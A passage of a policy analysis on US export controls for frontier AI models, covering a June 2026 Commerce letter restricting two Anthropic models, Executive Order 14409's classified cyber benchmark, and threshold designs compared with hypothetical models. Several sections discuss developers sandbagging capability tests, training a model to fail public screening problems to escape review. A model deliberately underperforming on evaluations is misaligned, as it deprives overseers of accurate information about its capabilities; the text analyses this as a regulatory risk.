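Commerce might reply that access can still transfer the technology through distillation, since a foreign laboratory can query a model at scale and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be easier than reconstructing a large program. But distillation would better justify restricting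 accounts that send millions of suspicious queries than blocking every foreign user.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user information necessary to develop a controlled cyberattack tool, the answer might need a license, just as an engineer's email containing the same information would. This is probably the best legal argument for controlling a model by its capabilities, because the control applies to the dangerous information itself. But it covers much less than Lutnick's order did. Most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so to control the whole model, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter names the models and doesn't mention individual outputs.

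Critics of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026. The vote suggests that many members thought BIS lacked authority over remote access. But a pending bill is only modest evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes want to confirm a power an agency may already have.

Other laws might not have worked better. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a separate emergency statute. But that act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have used the EAR's exemption for widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that users never receive the model, because Anthropic would have to say it had disseminated software that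 users could not download.

A court may never decide these questions in this case. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order vacated and signaled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web (2026)). Commerce withdrew the order a week later. In his later letters, Lutnick granted relief without giving up the theory behind the first one. When he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on June 26, he assumed that they had needed a license until then.

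### The request to limit GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer limited a model's release at the government's request. Mayer Brown doesn't name the company, but it was apparently OpenAI, launching GPT-5.6. The developer had shown the government what its models could do and was offering them first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It called this a short-term step toward a wider release in the coming weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

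A request like this avoids the legal questions about exports, because the developer agrees to it. The executive order President Trump signed on June 2 likewise set up a voluntary process. But developers now knew what could happen if they refused. Kessler told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if companies didn't follow the process in the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued that developers now needed government permission to release a frontier model. This overstates the law, though it may fairly describe how a cautious company would behave. Even when Anthropic announced the end of the license requirement, it said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners should get Mythos 5.

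According to the administration, Anthropic had refused to pause the release of Fable 5, whereas the developer of GPT-5.6 agreed to a limited launch. A company's willingness to cooperate may therefore have mattered as much as its model's capabilities, so the difference in treatment doesn't show that officials thought Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.6.

Politics may have mattered too. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down (Fortune (2026)). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. These events don't prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, but a published threshold would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

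### The letter against the four tests

Commerce named two models after a private assessment. Nobody had to pass a standard test, and Commerce didn't say what result would have avoided the control. The episode therefore can't show whether a capability threshold would be accurate, where the pass mark should be, or whether developers would sandbag to stay under it. The four tests can still be applied to what Commerce did.

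The letter did address a danger that a compute threshold would have missed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same training compute, so a compute threshold can't distinguish the version with strong safeguards from the one without them. A rule like 4E091 also wouldn't have restricted API access to either model.

But the letter was a poor fit for the danger in other ways. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the control left at least eight models available that could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also took a defensive tool away from US allies, which weakened their cyber capabilities, according to Axios. Commerce then restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5. This made sense because the first users were selected defenders, but it means the decision depended on who would use the model as well as what it could do.

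William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce who ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to look for alternatives. He also doubts that any technical fix for AI safeguards will be permanent. If each new bypass of the safeguards can bring back a license requirement, a foreign company might prefer a slightly worse model that it can count on.

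The letter provided very poor advance notice. Anthropic had no threshold to look up before the release, and if the person who spoke to Reuters is right, the government had already approved Fable 5. The four House members asked what guidance other developers could rely on, whether the government had held every model to the same standard, and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the control.

Anthropic accepted government intervention in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written earlier in June that the government should have the power to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also called for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical parameters that worry it and publish them under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, which would give developers a common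 understanding of where the threshold was.

A control that names a model doesn't depend on a test score, so a developer can't avoid it by lowering one. The developer might retrain the model and release it under a new name, but BIS could send another letter. The bigger weakness is that the government may depend on outsiders to report bypasses. A competitor could exaggerate a finding to get a rival's model taken down, and a developer might become less willing to share bad news about its own model. There is no evidence that Amazon exaggerated, and its stake in Anthropic gave it a reason not to. Anthropic later promised to report significant bypasses to the government quickly, but that promise is voluntary.

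Compliance was easy to check only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. A control limited to foreign users would be much harder to check. National Law Review (2026) warns that the requirement could apply to indirect use through internal tools, autonomous agents and any software that automatically sends requests to a controlled model. If an American software company built Fable 5 into a sales tool and one of its customers had an office in Madrid, Anthropic would see requests from the software company's account, but not necessarily the nationality of the person who typed them. To enforce the control without a global shutdown, BIS would need Anthropic's business customers to check their own users and keep records of those checks.

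## Proposals that use capability tests, alone or with compute

The June 2026 letter contained no threshold against which Anthropic could check its models. Other designs would give developers at least some idea of the threshold, but few of them are export controls on model weights. Most American proposals concern government review before a model's release, and the European Union's AI Act regulates models sold in the EU. The closest American proposal is Mayer Brown's suggestion that BIS publish the technical parameters that concern it, but the firm left BIS to choose them. The clearest proposal to restrict exports of weights partly by capability is a Chinese draft from October 2026.

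| Design | Who decides | Evidence | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the National Security Agency | Classified cyber benchmark | Voluntary review of up to 30 days |
| Published screen | Government reviewers | Public screen, then a classified test | Written decision by a deadline |
| Chinese-model line | Not reported | Comparison with the best Chinese open models | Possibly an easier release |
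| EU AI Act | European Commission | Training compute, then other evidence | Duties to test the model and reduce its risks |
| China's draft | Chinese trade authorities | Size, compute or world ranking | Export license |

### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a particular model has reached that threshold, after consulting other officials.

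Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. This is all voluntary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the review period was 90 days in a draft that Trump declined to sign in May. An even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory.

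Under the order, nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the June letter a "stark contradiction" of this promise. The letter and the promise are legally compatible, because the promise limits only what Section 3 authorizes, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Commerce claimed to be using one of those powers. Still, a developer that had read the order as a general promise not to require licenses would have had reason to feel misled.

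The agencies finished the framework for these reviews in August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the White House hadn't released the framework by October 13.

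Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed at the White House on August 4. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final release, which would make the model less likely to change much after the test.

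"State-of-the-art" is relative to a model's competitors, so a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April could fall outside the framework a year later if newer models have overtaken it. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House and developers may disagree about what counts as state of the art.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. That is fair, but the exemption also covers American open-weight models, which can be effectively restricted only before release, while they are still private. According to Xinhua, people briefed on the framework said that the government might review exempt models later if their capabilities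 jumped, but by then anyone who wanted an open-weight model could already have a copy.

BIS could turn the framework into an export control by requiring a license to export the weights of any model the NSA designates. The control would then be triggered by an official decision about a model's capabilities. Developers would also be much less willing to submit their models, because a designation, which now delays them by only a few weeks, would bring a license requirement.

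### How much of the test needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, strongly criticizes the order but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train on the tasks.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has argued more broadly for flexibility, telling a conference that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He exaggerates the speed, but a fixed cyber test could become too easy within months.

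Neither argument justifies keeping everything secret. The government could publish the kind of harm the test measures without damaging the test, as long as it kept the tasks secret. A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from hearing that the government was looking for models that can take over a small company's network, or that the pass mark was 50% on secret tasks. Keeping deadlines, appeal rights and the rules for choosing trusted partners secret has no obvious connection to protecting the benchmark.

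Hickok points out that developers' own staff may not learn their model's test results if they don't have security clearances, and that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. A company would have difficulty fixing a model, or contesting a decision about it, if its engineers couldn't see what the model did in the tests.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, because nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Independent assessment could make the results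 more reliable without revealing the test, but it wouldn't help developers predict how their models will do.

Another problem is that the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, want it to cover chemical, biological and nuclear risks too, and to include models that companies use internally and never release. They also warn that outside testers have sometimes had too little time to reach firm conclusions. Thirty days is enough to run a simulated network attack many times, but in the biology trial of novices, the laboratory work alone took eight weeks.

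The most basic weakness is that a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this as a potential gap in coverage. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers, a risk of any government testing program.

The Center for American Progress thinks the review is voluntary in name only, since developers saw what happened to Anthropic. It notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 widely only after the administration reportedly approved it on July 8. Both organizations could be right, because pressure works best on large companies that often deal with the government and much less well on a small developer that officials have never heard of. Axios reports that many companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out anyway.

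### A public screen in front of the secret test

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy proposes a compromise in which the government would keep its benchmark classified but publish a simpler "computing or capability screen" so developers can tell whether they face a review. She compares this to older export controls, under which officials published key lengths or hardware limits but kept their assessment methods secret.

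Suppose the public screen is a set of 100 hacking problems, and any model that solves at least 20 must go to the classified test. The screen can be imprecise as long as the problems are easy enough that a dangerous model would almost certainly solve 20 of them, even if many harmless models do too. A lower pass mark makes the screen less likely to miss a dangerous model but requires more reviews.

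De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. Developers could predict this under a compute screen but not under a capability screen, though she acknowledges that they can get around a compute threshold. The government would have to decide whether it cares more about advance notice or about catching small, dangerous models.

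An export rule could require a review for any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a capability threshold. Developers of very large models would then know early that they faced a review, and other developers would find out when they ran the public test problems. Developers could still game the capability test by training their models to fail the public problems. Checking a random sample of models with low reported scores would help, although the auditing game with sandbagging models suggests that testers would need permission to train the models as well as question them.

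De Mooy pays as much attention to procedure as to the threshold. She wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release its model by default. The government would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions, or restriction under a named legal authority. It would give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another body. The June letter met hardly any of these requirements.

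Release by default is reasonable for a hosted model but much riskier for exported weights, which nobody can take back. The default for weights might therefore have to be a short extension that a senior official must justify.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 discussion draft in Congress, combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing, according to De Mooy. It wouldn't make any of these a condition for an export license. The Center for American Progress describes two other 2026 bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to set rules for government restrictions on models.

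### A line set by Chinese open models

On July 13, 2026, the Washington Post reported that US officials and AI companies were discussing a release framework for American open-weight models, with the best Chinese open models as a reference point. A US model no more capable than the Chinese ones might get an easier release process. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* notes that the report relied on a single anonymous source, and that there was no published draft or White House confirmation. The report didn't establish which capabilities the government would compare.

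Some such discussions were certainly going on. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, had pitched the administration a framework for open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models*. But the reported line may have been only one idea among many.

The idea is still worth examining because it is a version of foreign availability, a standard consideration in export controls. An item has foreign availability if buyers can get something comparable from sources that the control doesn't reach. Under the EAR, the foreign item must be available, comparable in quality, and plentiful enough to make the US control ineffective. Quantity can be a serious constraint for machine tools, since a foreign factory can only build so many. But one published copy of an open-weight model can supply everyone who has the computers to run it, so the main question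 is whether the quality is comparable.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes the same point more generally. Congress found that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are usually less effective. When the government identifies emerging technologies to control, it has to consider:

- how far the technology has developed in other countries;
- how a control would affect its development in the United States;
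- how well a control would limit its spread abroad.

The statute doesn't say how to weigh these factors or when foreign availability should end a control. A threshold based on the capabilities of Chinese models would replace part of that judgment.

The usefulness of such a line depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimates a gap of about four months in overall ability, and AISI estimated four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen benchmarks, when it came out in July. That was three points below the best closed US model and six above GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader.

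A four-month lag leaves little time for licensing. If a developer applies on the day it finishes a leading model and BIS takes the full 90 days to decide, an equally capable model might be free to download about a month after the decision. With a seven-month lag, the control would be useful for about four months after the decision. Even a short delay could be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws that the new models can find. But an automatic expiration date, which ordinary control list entries don't have, would make sense for such a license requirement.

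Foreign availability also can't be the only test. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* distinguishes whether a capability is dangerous from whether it has already spread. A US model that translates poetry better than every Chinese model is above the Chinese line but doesn't need a license. If a US model can attack power stations, it is dangerous even if a Chinese model can do the same, although a US export license wouldn't reduce that danger much.

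A rule could combine the two questions. If D is the score at which a model becomes dangerous and F is the score of the best foreign open-weight model on the same test, a license would be required above

max(D, F)

With D at 50% and F at 10%, the line is 50%. If a Chinese developer then publishes a model that scores 75%, the line rises to 75%. This rule has the same structure as 4E091, which used the higher of 10^26 operations and X, but it compares test scores directly instead of converting them into a number of operations. However, testers would have to rerun the comparison whenever a strong open model appeared.

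*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes using evaluations to get more American model weights published. Developers would get some protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish, on a regular schedule, capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. This is one of the few American proposals that make a test of the model a condition for releasing its weights. The proposal isn't an export control, but published weights are available in every country at once, so the evaluators would face much the same question as a licensing officer. The institute acknowledges that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

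### Compute first and evidence second

The EU AI Act is the main enacted example of combining a compute threshold with evidence about capability. It imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based largely on capability that includes models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

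The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose a systemic risk despite its training compute. If it doesn't persuade the Commission, the extra duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as benchmark results, the model's size, its training data and its number of users. It can change the compute threshold without repeating the full legislative process. A developer can ask for a new assessment no earlier than six months after the model is designated.

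In the EU, a covered developer has to evaluate its model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, but it doesn't need a license to sell the model. A wrong classification therefore does less harm to a developer there than it would have under 4E091, where many foreign buyers faced a presumption of denial, so the EU can use a cruder threshold.

BIS could adapt this design. A developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would need a license unless it showed that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. BIS would probably have to run the tests itself, because developers that could avoid the license requirement with low scores would have a reason to sandbag. For models below the threshold, BIS can already send a developer an "is informed" letter, a power similar to the Commission's power to designate. The main change would be to publish the criteria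 for sending one.

The way a rule combines compute and test results matters a great deal. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones are above the compute threshold, and that a capability test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the threshold's errors are independent of the test's.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
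|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 80% | 30% |
| Capability test alone | 90% | 5% |
| Both required | 72% | 1.5% |
| Either is enough | 98% | 33.5% |

The third row shows the results of testing only models above the compute threshold. This exempts nearly all harmless models from licensing, but it misses more dangerous ones than either method does alone. Many supporters of two-stage designs emphasize the reduction in testing and say less about the dangerous models missed. Requiring a license for any model that exceeds the threshold or fails the test catches almost all dangerous models, but BIS would have to test small models too, and a third of harmless models would need licenses.

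The European design is more flexible than either. If every harmless model above the compute threshold received an exemption and the Commission found every dangerous model below it, the outcome would depend only on the quality of the capability evidence. Compute would determine who was covered in the meantime. In practice, the Commission will find some dangerous models below the threshold late or not at all.

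A lower compute threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but require more tests. The extra testing may be manageable if the tests run automatically, but not if they need laboratory trials.

### China's draft control on model weights

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a license for the other 26. The consultation on the draft ran until November 15.

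The draft would restrict the weights and source code of certain large models, but press accounts differ on which ones. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Important data is information that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Citing the South China Morning Post, Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) adds a threshold of 10^26 operations and suggests that models meeting the technical thresholds could be restricted even if they weren't trained on important data.

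Of the triggers, parameter count is the easiest to verify, because an official with a copy of the weights can count them. But it is a weaker indicator of a model's capability than compute, and it would soon cover many more models. Kimi K3 is already large enough to be covered, and Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

The top-ten ranking is a kind of capability threshold. It saves the government from designing its own test, but a model can drop out of the top ten because an American company releases a better one. A developer negotiating a sale abroad could therefore need a license in March but not in April, even if its model hasn't changed. Usage is also a poor measure of danger, and a high safety ranking is an even weaker reason to restrict a model.

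The ranking makes more sense if China also wants to protect a commercial advantage. ChinaTalk notes that recent additions to the catalogue have mostly been technologies, such as rare earth processing, where China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. The Commerce Ministry's stated reason is security. Its spokesperson said that technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code by itself could be used against critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If this risk were the only concern, a cyber test would be a better trigger than a ranking.

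In other ways, the draft resembles 4E091. It excludes technology that is already public, and access through an API would remain unrestricted, according to Shivam. Putting a covered model on a foreign server would count as an export. A Chinese company that owned the server might get an automatic license, which Global Times says allows an export to go ahead once the company has registered it. The ministry says that open-source development would also qualify.

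The ministries began collecting information before the final rule, and companies already have to register exports of any of the 40 technologies. ChinaTalk suggests that this will give officials better data for deciding what to license. BIS could similarly require developers to report planned exports of weights, along with their compute and test results, before it chose a threshold.

The draft could also affect any US threshold based on Chinese open models. If Chinese developers published fewer of their best models, foreign availability would grow more slowly and a US control would stay useful for longer. It is too early to say whether this will happen, because the automatic licenses might leave open releases mostly unchanged.

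### Four invented models

To compare these designs, suppose four companies each want to send a closed-weight model to a customer's data center in India. The danger is a network attack like The Last Ones, and a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds in at least half its attempts. The testers measure every success rate correctly. The best Chinese open model succeeds in 10% of its attempts.

| Model | Training operations | Success rate |
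|---|---|---|
| Summit, a leading general-purpose model | 3 × 10^26 | 80% |
| Freight, a large but inefficient model | 2 × 10^26 | 5% |
| Lockpick, a small hacking specialist | 6 × 10^24 | 70% |
| Pebble, a small customer-service model | 10^24 | 0% |

An ideal control would catch Summit and Lockpick but not the other two. In the next table, "caught" means the developer would need a license, except under the executive order, where it means only a voluntary review. The Chinese rule is applied as if the developers were Chinese, none of the models had two trillion parameters, and crossing any one technical threshold were enough to trigger it.

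| Design | Summit | Freight | Lockpick | Pebble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations alone | Caught | Caught | Missed | Free |
| Executive Order 14409 | Delayed up to 30 days, if submitted | Free | Missed, unless submitted | Free |
| Compute screen at 10^26, then a classified test | Caught | Delayed, then free | Missed | Free |
| Public capability screen, then a classified test | Caught | Free | Caught | Free |
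| Higher of the danger and Chinese-model lines | Caught | Free | Caught | Free |
| EU-style presumption at 10^25 | Caught | Delayed, then free | Missed until designated | Free |
| China's draft | Caught | Caught | Missed, unless in the top ten | Free |

Every design handles Summit and Pebble reasonably well, except that the executive order relies on volunteers. These are the models whose capability is in line with their compute, so measuring either gives much the same result.

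Under a rule like 4E091, Freight's developer would probably lose the Indian customer over a model that is poor at hacking. Adding a capability test for models that cross the compute threshold would reduce that loss to a delay of about a month. This is a real improvement, and BIS could make it without testing any model below 10^26 operations.

Lockpick is much harder to catch. The two designs that catch it reliably do so because they apply to models of every size, so someone also has to test Pebble, or at least run the public screen on it. Mertens and colleagues studied only a sample of language models, and those came out at roughly 27 a month. An automated public screen could handle that number, but a team running classified tests probably couldn't.

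Lockpick's developer also has the strongest reason to cheat. If it trains the model to fail the public problems, the model moves from "caught" to "missed" in both of those rows. The developer's advertising might reveal the cheating, but a company that built the model for a single foreign buyer wouldn't need to advertise.

The results can also change over time. If a Chinese developer published an open model with a 75% success rate, the combined line would rise to 75% and Lockpick would no longer need a license. Summit would still need one, although its advantage would be only five percentage points. Under the executive order, both might stop being state of the art and drop out of the review.

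Under the EU-style design, how much BIS can do about Lockpick depends on when officials find out about it. If a security researcher reports the model while its weights are still in the United States, BIS can send the developer a letter that day. If the report comes a week after the weights reach India, BIS can restrict further exports and updates, but the customer will already have a working copy.
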